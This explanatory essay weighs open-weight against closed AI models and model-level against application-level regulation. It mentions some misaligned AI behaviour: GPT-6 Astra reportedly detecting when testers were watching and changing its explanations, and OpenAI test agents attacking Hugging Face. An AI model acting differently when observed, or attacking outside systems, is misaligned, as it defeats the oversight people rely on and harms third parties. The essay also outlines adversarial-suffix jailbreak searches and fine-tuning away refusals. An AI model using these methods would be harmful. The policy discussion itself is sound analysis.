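# The case for open AI models and application-level rules instead of frontier-model regulation

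## What open weights are and where a rule can apply

An open-weight model is an AI model that its developer publishes for download, so that anyone can run it on their own machines and alter it. Examples include Meta's Llama models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. The companies behind ChatGPT and Claude instead keep their models on their own servers, and the public uses them through a website, an app or a programming interface. Since 2023, researchers, companies and lawmakers have argued over which arrangement is safer. They have also debated the related question of whether the law should regulate the people who develop the most capable models or only the people who put models to use. One camp thinks AI gets safer when developers release models openly and lawmakers regulate the uses. The other fears that someone will use a capable enough open model to cause mass deaths, and that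 a rule about uses would reach that person too late.

### What is in the file

A modern AI model consists of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between those units. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer sets the weights by running enormous numbers of examples through the network, with an algorithm adjusting the connections a little when the output is wrong. The model's knowledge ends up spread across the weights, so there is no easy way to remove a single piece of information without retraining, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) points out.

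OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released two open-weight models in August 2025, its first since 2019. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger has 116.8 billion weights, which fit in a file of about 61 gibibytes, the size of a big video game. Training it took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. It runs on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller model runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes, about what a decent laptop has. So the original developer bears nearly all the expense, and later users pay for a download and some electricity.

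People in this dispute often say "open source" when they mean open-weight. Open source is the stricter term. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires in version 1.0 of its AI definition that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

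Few well-known models meet that standard. OpenAI released gpt-oss under the very permissive Apache 2.0 licence but described its training data in only a few sentences. Meta attaches restrictive terms to Llama and does not release the training code, as Bengio and colleagues note. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024) gives OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, as examples of models more open than Llama 3. With the weights alone, outsiders can test what a model does, but according to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, they also need the training data to trace a bias to its source.

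Closed models also differ in how much access they allow. Google never let outsiders use its Flamingo model. Anthropic lets other companies' software send requests to Claude. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 (train it further on their own examples) but keeps the weights on its own machines.

### One product, two routes

Suppose a small firm wants to sell doctors a tool that drafts the notes of a consultation.

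If the firm builds on GPT-5, every request goes to a server run by OpenAI or one of its cloud partners. OpenAI can watch the traffic for signs of abuse, change a filter for all its customers at once, close the firm's account or switch the model off. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists these as the powers a developer keeps as long as the weights stay private. Anthropic uses such powers over Claude. Its automated systems screen queries for hacking and biological weapons risks, and it can shut accounts down, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article. The firm sees what its own doctors type. It can give the model instructions, add its own checks and cut off a doctor who abuses the tool, but it cannot look inside the model or stop OpenAI from retiring it. The doctor can correct the notes or cancel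 the subscription.

With closed access, much of the protection lies outside the model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Such a system may also have a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. Anyone who downloads a set of weights gets the model without the system. Closed access can still be misused, since customers can word requests to get past the safeguards, and Srikumar and colleagues add that fine-tuning through the developer's service can weaken them. The advantage of closed access is that the developer can notice and respond.

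If the firm builds on gpt-oss-120b instead, it uses a model that OpenAI stopped controlling on the day of release. OpenAI admits in the model card that a determined attacker could fine-tune the model until it stopped refusing harmful requests, and that the company could then neither add protection nor withdraw access.

A host's control over a model depends on the kind of hosting. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, stores weights for download. It can delete a model from the site, which deters casual users, but copies people have already downloaded keep working. Companies such as Together run models on their own machines for paying customers. They know which model is running and could watch for misuse much as the builder of an application could. If a firm runs the model itself, on rented cloud servers or its own hardware, the developer can't see how the model is used. If the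 firm owns the hardware, no one else outside the firm can either.

The doctor sees the same screen as before, but the firm can now fine-tune the model on its own records, as the makers of Meditron did when they adapted Llama to medicine, without patients' details leaving the building. The firm also takes on safety work that OpenAI does for its closed customers, because OpenAI warns that some builders will have to add safeguards to match those around its own products.

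But anyone who downloads the weights can bypass the firm, acting as host, builder and user and deciding alone what the model may do. Terms of use do little to stop them. In March 2023 Meta tried to limit the first LLaMA to approved researchers, but the weights were soon circulating on file-sharing networks. Kapoor and colleagues take this as proof that restrictions on who may download a model are hard to enforce. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could bypass its developer in the same way. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) treats a leak and a deliberate release alike in this respect, because in both cases the developer cannot shut down what others build. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights.

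### Where a rule can apply

A law can apply to the developer before a model is released. According to Zhang, California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, to disclose how they govern and reduce risk, whatever people later use the models for. This approach is called model-level regulation, and lawmakers often decide whom it covers with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a duty applies. Basdevant and colleagues give the thresholds as 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which his successor revoked.

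The developer of an open model has to do any safety work before publishing the weights. A law can require both Anthropic and a company that gives its weights away to test a model before release, but a duty to monitor use, or to be able to switch the model off, would mean very little for the second company. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* therefore advises developers to offer a model through a controlled service first, and to publish the weights only after enough time has passed without serious trouble. OpenAI voluntarily tested gpt-oss by fine-tuning copies of the larger gpt-oss model towards biological and cyber harm, to see how far an attacker might get. It concluded that even these copies stayed below the level it classes as "High" capability.

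A law can also apply to whoever builds or uses a product for a given purpose, which is called application-level regulation. Under a New York City law enforced since 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants must first obtain an independent audit of the tool for bias. The duty is the same whether the tool runs on GPT-5 or on a downloaded Llama. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Regulate the products* that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued for this approach in September 2026, when he told a meeting on AI convened by King Charles that lawmakers should regulate products.

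Hosts and the companies that adapt models fall between these two points. Srikumar and colleagues think the debate tends to overlook them, although both can do a fair amount to limit harm.

### Three kinds of harm

People on both sides say "AI risk" and mean quite different things by it.

Some of the harms are everyday ones, such as a hiring tool that marks down women or a chatbot that gives a patient bad advice. Usually nobody intended the harm, and a court can find the product's seller and buyer. Legislators write application-level rules with such cases in mind, and it makes little difference to the rejected applicant whether the underlying model was open. The *International AI Safety Report* leaves bias out of its 2026 edition to concentrate on dangers that arise at the frontier of capability, so it is of little help on hiring tools.

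Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. Zhang names the two threats that the literature flags most: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offensive hacking. The person responsible may have no product or customers, only a model on a home computer, so it matters a great deal whether a developer has published the weights. According to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued in late September 2026 that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Fraud and faked sexual images are also deliberate and do real damage, but they fall far short of catastrophe, and they often pass through an app or a platform that a rule can reach.

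Loss of control can happen without anyone misusing an AI system. Bengio and colleagues use the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in the relevant areas. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a test attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many open models. According to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, called what happened a set of engineering problems, of the kind that aviation solved by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. OpenAI was testing its own agents, and open release played no part in the attack. Openness affects loss of control more narrowly, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot push a correction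 out to every copy.

Ng argues that the law should hold the people who direct an AI responsible, just as nobody blames the hammer when a person dents a wall with it. The analogy is hard to fault for a biased hiring tool, but the two camps dispute whether it still works for an AI that could help one person start an epidemic, or that could keep acting after its user stops directing it.

### The two camps

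Andrew Ng, former Meta AI research head Yann LeCun, and Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, support open models and application-level rules. LeCun and Ng regard talk of extinction as hype. *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ng also called such talk a publicity wave meant to shape regulation. He made a similar argument to a US Senate forum in 2023. Howard worries mainly that strict control of models would concentrate power in a few hands. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, are on the other side of the debate. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with LeCun. Hinton warned in September 2026 that an AI could derive subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people, with no bad actor involved.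 Hinton and Bengio backed SB 1047, a failed 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest models, while LeCun, Ng and Howard opposed it. Bengio's report recommends no particular policy, but it states that developers should not release open weights without first evaluating the risks.

Some people accept only part of either position. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that an uncontrolled release leaves a model "entirely out of your hands". LeCun accused him in November 2026 of hyping the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models. Yet NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reports that Amodei had said in July that Anthropic never advocated a ban on open weights, and had called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. *Open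 Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, by a blogger who signs as danielms (2026), is much stricter than Amodei on development and more lenient on release. The post calls for governments to stop frontier development outright, but argues that this does not require a ban on open weights, because the systems most likely to improve themselves past anyone's control are the unreleased ones inside the leading companies, which are well ahead of anything the public can download. The blogger discloses working at a company that serves open-weight models.

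## The argument that open models spread power and allow scrutiny

Supporters of open models mainly argue that open release keeps a few companies from controlling a technology everyone will come to depend on, and that models become safer when outsiders can examine how they work inside.

### LeCun on who controls information

LeCun made the argument about power in a keynote at the United Nations in New York on 23 June 2026, during a day on open-source AI described in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1* (Richardson, 2026). According to the United Nations transcript, he began by saying that people with a question now ask an AI assistant instead of going to the library or the primary source. He expects assistants to hear and eventually see whatever their owners do, so that most of what people learn about the world will pass through an AI system.

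He also claimed that no AI system is unbiased. This is easy to accept, since a developer chooses which texts to train on and which answers to reward, and those choices affect what a model tells people about a border dispute or a religious custom. LeCun worries that a handful of companies on the US West Coast and in China will make the systems everyone uses and keep them proprietary. The systems' biases would then shape culture, language and politics in countries that had no say in them. He thinks democracies need many AI assistants for the same reason they need many newspapers.

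Most countries lack the money or talent to build their own leading language model. LeCun proposes a shared open model that any government, company or charity can download and fine-tune for the people it serves. He wants countries to train it together through a collaboration called Project Tapestry.

The argument about information requires only that AI assistants be popular, even if they aren't especially clever. LeCun also thinks people have greatly overstated the danger of AI-assisted hacking and bioweapons. Someone who disagrees with him can still accept the argument about information, but would then have two dangers to weigh against each other.

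The week before LeCun spoke at the UN, the US government had blocked foreigners from using Fable and Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable models at the time. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes LeCun comparing the block to a ban on the printing press. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that the government was now able and willing to stop a frontier model from spreading. Sergio Gago, chief technology officer of the software company Cloudera, spoke after LeCun and said the block had made his speech easier to write. He asked the audience to imagine a world where everyone had to hire staff from the same four companies, which set their skills and salaries and could withdraw them at any time. A hospital that relies on a closed model is in roughly that position, whereas the block would not have affected a hospital that had downloaded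 its model.

A company can also change a closed model without withdrawing it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) recounts how Anthropic reversed course after researchers criticised it for altering a model's behaviour without telling users. Konwinski objects that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make. The objection seems fair, though the reversal also shows that customers and researchers have some influence over a closed developer.

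### Howard on the gap that safety rules could create

Howard (2023) makes an older and more alarming version of the power argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. The essay began as an attempt to find flaws in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for developers of the most capable models and possibly licences to deploy or even develop those models.

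Howard argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep the model itself from the public and allow only a narrow service built on top of it, as ChatGPT was built on GPT-4. People inside the company can still fine-tune the full model, study its internals and use it to build a better one, so their lead grows.

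Howard then considers two futures. If AI is useful but limited, the rules would be unnecessary and might protect some incumbents, which Howard thinks society could live with. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the gap between those with the full model and those without it becomes intolerable. Companies and governments would pay around $100 million, by Howard's estimate, to train their own. Criminals would bribe or blackmail employees for a copy, since the weights are only a file. Ambitious people would seek jobs at the developers or on the licensing board, which could become the most powerful body in the world. Howard compares restricting AI to the old practice of restricting education and the vote to an elite, and the title's "Dislightenment" comes from this comparison.

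The argument is strong because it accepts the other side's premise. People who want licensing usually expect AI to become enormously powerful, and Howard asks who would hold that power under their rules. But he claims both that controls would concentrate power and that they can't work, because weights are easy to copy and volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train new models. Both claims can be true only if controls stop law-abiding people but not states, rich companies and thieves. That may well happen, but a model stolen by only a few intelligence agencies and criminal gangs is still available to far fewer people than one anybody can download. Howard answers that most people are decent and would use AI to protect themselves, but this depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

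### How much power open weights actually spread

The cost of making a model limits how much power a release can spread. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the computing used to make the largest Llama 2 model cost Meta between $1.7 million and $3.4 million, while answering a 750-word prompt with it costs a few cents at most. The paper puts the computing cost of the leading models of 2023 at $10 million to $100 million and cites a projection of $1 billion to $10 billion in the following years. Any company on a list of the world's 2,000 largest could afford $100 million, as Howard had noted, but far fewer could afford $10 billion.

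Open weights don't change who owns the computing power. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy on technology, told LeCun that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power available for training AI, China 15, Europe 10, and the five billion people elsewhere 5. These shares add up to 105, so they can only be rough. *All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, compares today's AI to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s, but points out that computers later became smaller and more widely spread, whereas AI systems keep getting bigger and moving into larger data centres. LeCun hopes countries can pool their computers. He told the UN that such a collaboration could overtake the proprietary systems, but also said that the models individual countries have built so far are good but not near the top.

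Open release spreads the power to use and adapt a model much more than the power to build one. This matters for LeCun's argument because some of the biases he worries about enter during the original training. Seger and colleagues quote researchers who point out that people building a model from scratch make significant "editorial" decisions. A Kenyan developer can fine-tune a downloaded model to speak better Swahili and give locally sensible answers, but can't change the data it was originally trained on. Fine-tuning makes assistants more varied, but those built on the same model still share whatever fine-tuning leaves unchanged.

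The developer also still decides whether to release anything at all. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports LeCun's account of how Meta came to publish Llama 2. Meta's leaders debated it every week, with LeCun and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, arguing for release, until Mark Zuckerberg decided to go ahead. An industry of start-ups grew up around the model, but by the summer of 2026, according to the same article, Meta had "clammed up". The start-ups had no say in either decision. They could keep the files they had, but a model that gets no successor falls behind within a year or so. LeCun seems to see the problem, since his sharpest warning at the RAISE conference, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, was about AI sovereignty now that Llama is fading.

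With Meta pulling back from open models, the leading ones mostly come from Chinese companies, which often publish their weights. This fits poorly with LeCun's picture of proprietary systems from two countries. A European ministry that wants to avoid depending on American companies can download a Chinese model that nobody can then switch off. But LeCun's claim that every system is biased applies to Chinese models too, and the ministry has no more influence over how the next version is developed than it would with an American model.

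Seger and colleagues note that "democratising" AI can mean spreading its development, its use, its profits or the decisions about how to govern it. They think open release does most for development and least for governance, since the public gains no vote over what the big companies do next. It spreads profits to some degree, because users of a free model keep the money they earn with it and start-ups can undercut the large developers. But a company that gives a model away also benefits, because outsiders improve it without pay and become potential recruits who already know its tools.

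These limits weaken the argument but do not defeat it. Gago made a similar point from the other side when he told the UN that published weights running on one vendor's cloud and data formats are a locked system with "an open door painted into it", though he still wanted the weights. A customer who can move a model to another supplier has bargaining power that a customer of a closed model lacks, even if neither could train a model.

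### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they protect it from competitors. LeCun accuses the leading closed developers of attempting this by frightening governments. Before the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, he told the Financial Times that regulating AI research would strengthen the big companies, and he attributed their calls for regulation to a "superiority complex", according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. When Anthropic later reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human help, LeCun accused the company of using questionable studies to push for rules that would shut out open models, The Decoder reported.

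David Sacks, then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, made the charge famous. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes a post of 14 October 2025 in which Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. He was still repeating the charge in August 2026. As Fortune (2026) explains his argument, Anthropic persuades the government that AI is dangerous, the government imposes strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, and the start-ups and open models disappear.

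The companies do have a motive. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 that open-weight models trail the leading American closed ones by just over four months. Customers can run those open models more cheaply on their own machines. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that OpenAI and Anthropic have many users but lack "huge moats", or durable advantages over competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the two companies were both warning Washington about powerful open-weight models, despite competing fiercely for customers. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing suspicious.

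But Loke also believes that the companies have real safety concerns alongside their commercial ones, and von Thun thinks they hold many of their views on safety sincerely. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called Sacks's accusation "perplexing", according to The Decoder, which linked the quarrel to the company's support for California's SB 53. That law's disclosure duties and whistleblower protections seem unlikely to drive anyone out of business. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that dismissing safety as a commercial tactic was convenient for people who want AI to move faster. The charge also fits some of the worried people badly, since it's not obvious how rules against open models would enrich Bengio, for example.

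At the VivaTech trade fair in June 2026, LeCun made the most extreme version of his claim, that companies like Anthropic are lobbying to make open source illegal. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban. According to a more careful account in the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a few of the people who want strict AI rules have proposed policies that open-weight models couldn't survive, but they regard this as a side effect and not the goal.

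Both sides have financial interests in the debate. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter, while Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into political committees that promote AI. Lobbying and campaign spending are different, so these figures compare only scale. LeCun worked for Meta when he first made the charge, and Meta's strategy at the time was to give models away. Many companies that defend open weights also profit from them. Nvidia sells chips for running models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the machines.

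A company can exaggerate a danger for profit and the danger can still be real, so the evidence on biological weapons or hacking has to be judged separately from the company's motives. The accusation that companies exaggerate is much more useful as a warning about how to write rules. Existing developers could easily capture a board that consults them before licensing new models. A duty to publish test results would be harder to abuse, especially if it applied only to very expensive models. Von Thun advises governments to worry about safety but to keep the companies from forming a "safety cartel" that decides what safety means.

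### What outsiders can find

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) makes the fullest case that open models allow scrutiny. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, read it as an attempt to prevent US restrictions on open models. He counted 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 the next day. Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, Google and the Linux Foundation signed, and OpenAI joined later.

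The signatories argue that closed models are not safe just because they are closed. Thieves can steal them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If a few closed models serve everyone, a fault in one model or a bad decision by the company that runs it affects all of that model's users. They add that when the weights are public, researchers everywhere can examine a model's behaviour, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. The letter gives no example of this. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that modified copies are hard to trace.

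Howard had already made much the same argument. He applied a principle from computer security, that hiding how a system works is a poor way to protect it. He also quoted a joint submission to the US government in which AI policy groups at Stanford and Princeton warned that flaws in a closed model might go unnoticed until they caused harm.

Seger and colleagues, who are mostly sceptical of open release, give a good example of access to weights making a difference. In 2023 researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to search automatically for strings of characters that make a model obey a harmful request when added to the end of it. With the weights, a program can calculate which changes to the string bring the model closer to complying, instead of guessing. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers had never seen. The closed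 developers learned that their models shared a weakness, but so did people who wanted to exploit it. Seger and colleagues present the result as a risk of open release, since one open model exposed the faults of others. Supporters of openness could fairly count it as a success, because the faults already existed.

When Wei and colleagues tried to measure how training a model to follow instructions changes it, they had to leave out the comparison between OpenAI's GPT-3 and its instruction-trained relative, InstructGPT, because they couldn't tell whether that training was the only difference between the two. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations, needs even more access, because researchers have to change the internals and see what happens. Seger and colleagues agreed that this takes nearly full access, but thought in 2023 that the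 methods were still too immature to work on the largest models, so opening those would help little for the moment.

Outsiders can also learn a fair amount from a closed model. The Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before release, largely by prompting it. But the public relies on the developer to disclose a closed model's less visible behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had begun to detect when testers were watching and to change its written explanations accordingly, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this, but outsiders can't examine the weights to find out how far the behaviour goes.

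Open weights leave two large problems. Most open-weight developers keep their training data private, so the origin of a bias stays hidden, and nobody can make the owners of downloaded copies install a fix. Openness can also produce the single point of failure that the letter's signatories fear, because if thousands of products use the same downloaded model, they all inherit its flaws.

### The comparison with open-source software

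Nearly everyone who defends open models appeals to the history of software. LeCun told the UN that in the late 1990s, a company that wanted a website had to buy proprietary machines and operating systems from firms like Sun Microsystems, and that within a few years cheap hardware running open-source software had wiped out that business. The signatories of the letter add that open-source software now supports most of the internet and that the US military uses it. LeCun thinks AI will inevitably move to open platforms too, because they are cheaper, more secure and easier to run locally.

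The comparison with open-source software holds up well on cost and independence. A firm that runs an open model can change suppliers, inspect its own system and keep working if the developer goes bankrupt, as it can with the Linux operating system. Seger and colleagues accept that sharing software has brought large benefits for thirty years. They expect open models to have a similar effect in one area, finding new uses for a model and fitting it into products.

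The comparison with open-source software fails first on readability. People who say that software is safer when many people inspect it assume that the inspectors can see the problem. Programmers write source code for other programmers to read, so a volunteer can look at a faulty line and see what is wrong with it. Nobody can do that with 116 billion weights. Outsiders mostly study an open model as they would a closed one, by giving it inputs and watching the outputs, although they can do so without limits and can also experiment on its internals.

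Open models also differ from open-source software in how they are built. A student with a laptop can rewrite part of Linux and produce a complete new version, or fine-tune a small model, but repeating the original training of a leading model would cost a fortune. Improvements from thousands of volunteers don't simply add up to a better model the way they do in a shared program. Project Tapestry would have to solve this problem.

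A patch for a software bug is usually small and removes the bug completely. Seger and colleagues explain that faults in models are harder to fix because developers often don't know what causes a bad behaviour, some biases come from the training data and may be impossible to remove, and a model whose answers vary between attempts may still occasionally produce a harmful one.

Even a good fix works only if people install it. Much software updates itself automatically, though Seger and colleagues point out that developers who build on open-source software often fail to install patches. They also note a difference in motive, which seems to be the most important difference between software and models. A software patch protects the person who installs it, but a safety update to a model often protects other people by taking an ability away from the person who installs it. Someone who uses an image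 generator to make nude pictures has good reason to stay on the old version, and so does a fraudster.

This suggests that the analogy works for some faults and fails for others. Suppose researchers discover that an open medical model gives wrong doses for children. Clinics will want the correction, and the model's users will spread it much as Linux users would. If the researchers discover that the model gives good advice on poisoning a reservoir, the few people who would use that advice will keep the version they have. Howard calls copying software "sharing" and objects to the word "proliferation", which people normally use about nuclear weapons. "Sharing" seems right for the dosing case, but "proliferation" seems right for the reservoir case.

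### Other ways to get the same benefits

Seger and colleagues think that open release has been good for most software and most AI so far, but that some highly capable models will be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They ask what people want from openness and whether there is a safer way to get it.

To allow scrutiny, they suggest that developers release a model in stages through their own service, starting with a weaker version, and watch how people use each version before releasing the next. Outside auditors would get deeper access, including the ability to fine-tune, through a special research interface or a supervised download. Developers could also pay members of the public who report dangerous model behaviour. To spread power, they suggest letting panels of citizens deliberate on big decisions, putting democratically selected boards inside the companies, and regulating with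 safeguards against capture. They also think people can benefit from some models without having the models themselves. For example, an AI that can design both medicines and poisons could stay in a controlled laboratory while the medicines went to everyone who needed them.

They acknowledge weaknesses in these ideas. A company that releases slowly may lose customers to one that doesn't, unless the law binds both. A model downloaded under supervision can leak. Companies that choose their own auditors can choose friendly ones, and a researcher who may run only the experiments that a company allows has what the paper calls "independence by permissions". To address this, the authors want mandatory audits and an independent body that decides which researchers get access. When OpenAI tried paying for reports about ChatGPT, it received over 1,500 submissions but concluded that they contained few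 discoveries its own testers hadn't already made. Crowds might find less than supporters of openness expect, or people might not be able to find much through a chat window, which is why supporters want the weights, or both.

Howard's earlier essay replies that a service exposes only a small part of the model, and that the company decides how much. Konwinski would add that the leaders of these companies may be thoughtful but that "good intentions are not a governance system". An independent body with legal powers would partly answer this objection, because the company would no longer choose who inspects the model. One of the closed developers has asked for something along these lines. In June 2026, Axios reported that Amodei wanted mandatory testing and audits of frontier models, and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release when outside assessors found unacceptable risks.

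That would help scrutiny a lot but do less to address LeCun's worry about power, as the block on Fable and Mythos shows. A national government that oversees a closed model answers at best to its own citizens, and the people who lost access in June 2026 were foreigners. A hospital in Lyon has no say in democratic oversight in Washington. Von Thun suggests competition law and rules that make AI products work with one another, so that customers can switch suppliers more easily. These would help the hospital if it had an alternative, and open models are one of the few alternatives that no government can shut off.

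Seger and colleagues accept that a model too risky to publish today may become safe to publish later, once society has better defences. Such a delay already exists by accident, because open models trail closed ones. Mozilla estimates the lag at about four months, while Astral Codex Ten estimates that it has been about six months for several years. But the length of the delay depends on how fast competitors catch up, and nobody checks whether the defences are ready when it ends.

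## The argument for regulating applications, not models

Supporters of open models want rules too, as long as lawmakers leave the models themselves alone. Andrew Ng gives the simplest account of why.

### Ng's electric motor

In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng (2023) uses Nikola Tesla's alternating-current motor as an example of a technology, a tool with many uses. A blender or an electric car that contains the motor is an application, which serves a particular purpose. It is hard to say how dangerous motors are in general, but fairly easy to say what could go wrong with a blender and to write a safety standard for it.

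Ng divides AI the same way. A model that engineers are testing in a data centre is technology, and a medical diagnosis program that uses the model is an application. In *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), a letter from a few weeks earlier, he also counted a chat website as an application.

Ng argues against compute thresholds by comparing AI models to motors. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could drive the machinery in a bioweapons lab, and nobody proposes to regulate motors by horsepower. A small model can likewise give bad medical advice or produce disinformation. He would base duties on an application's purpose and reach, so a chat service with 100 million users would face heavier duties than a research project with 100.

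Ng uses the motor analogy again in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), his argument against California's SB 1047. He argues that if motor manufacturers were liable for every harmful use of their motors, they would shut down or make motors too weak to be useful. That might stop some people from building guided bombs, but hospitals would also lose their dialysis machines.

Ng's motor analogy works well against the idea that size alone makes a model dangerous in everyday use. It is weaker for a person acting alone, because someone who wants a guided bomb has to build nearly all of it around the motor, while someone with a language model may only have to ask it a question. If that person runs a downloaded model, lawmakers who follow Ng's advice to regulate applications will have only the user to regulate.

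Governments also control some materials, such as enriched uranium, before anyone makes anything from them. Ng rejects the nuclear comparison because AI helps people make better decisions, while nuclear weapons blow up cities. That is true of AI's typical uses today, but the case for controlling a material early depends on how bad its worst use is as well as how many good uses it has. Supporters and opponents of regulating models disagree about how bad AI's worst use is.

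### What a model cannot see

Ng credits the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor with the point that safety is a property of applications. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that whether an output causes harm usually depends on information the model doesn't have.

Their best example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails people to trick them into opening a malicious file or web page. The email might say that a project deadline is close and ask the recipient to click a link. Only the page behind the link is malicious, and the model has no access to it. To be sure that a model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails, including honest marketing.

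Narayanan and Kapoor think a model that could never help a would-be bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering questions, because most of what such a person needs to ask concerns ordinary laboratory work. Someone spreading disinformation can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research which found that true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

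They conclude that safeguards inside a model will let disguised requests through and refuse innocent ones, and that defenders should instead concentrate on the places where attackers use the model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, for example, stop phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them.

Advocates of application-level rules allow exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so developers should train models to refuse to produce it. Advocates also accept that closed developers have an advantage in monitoring, because an analyst who can review hundreds of queries from one account has far more evidence than a model that must judge one request at a time.

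Refusals can't catch a careful attacker who hides the purpose of each request, but many attackers are careless, and some say what they want. AI systems also do longer jobs now than they did in 2024. An agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has the whole scheme in its context, unless the attacker splits the work between separate sessions. Testers can also measure a model's capabilities without knowing who will use it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this last point. They want testers to find out what new things a model lets attackers do so that others can prepare, and they prefer outside testers because a developer has little reason to look for misuse it can't prevent.

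### What the rules would cover

Application-level regulation relies mostly on existing institutions. Sector regulators, such as those that approve medical devices or supervise banks, would set standards for AI products in their fields. Ng wants them to make sure that medical devices and self-driving cars are safe and that lending software doesn't discriminate. Howard, in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, a 2024 submission to the bill's authors, asks for rules on health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Ng also praised the EU AI Act's rules on software for sorting job applications and predicting crime. The EU has since postponed those rules.

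Product liability can apply where model regulation does not. It lets an injured person claim compensation from the maker of a defective product, generally without proving that the maker was careless. Gomes (2026) finds in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive places this liability on companies that deploy modified models. The EU's rules for general-purpose models may not reach those companies, because someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. Gomes points out that removing a model's safeguards takes so little computing that it falls below that threshold.

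Criminal law applies to people who commit fraud, break into computers or kill, whatever tool they use, so lawmakers need few new offences to cover crimes committed with AI.

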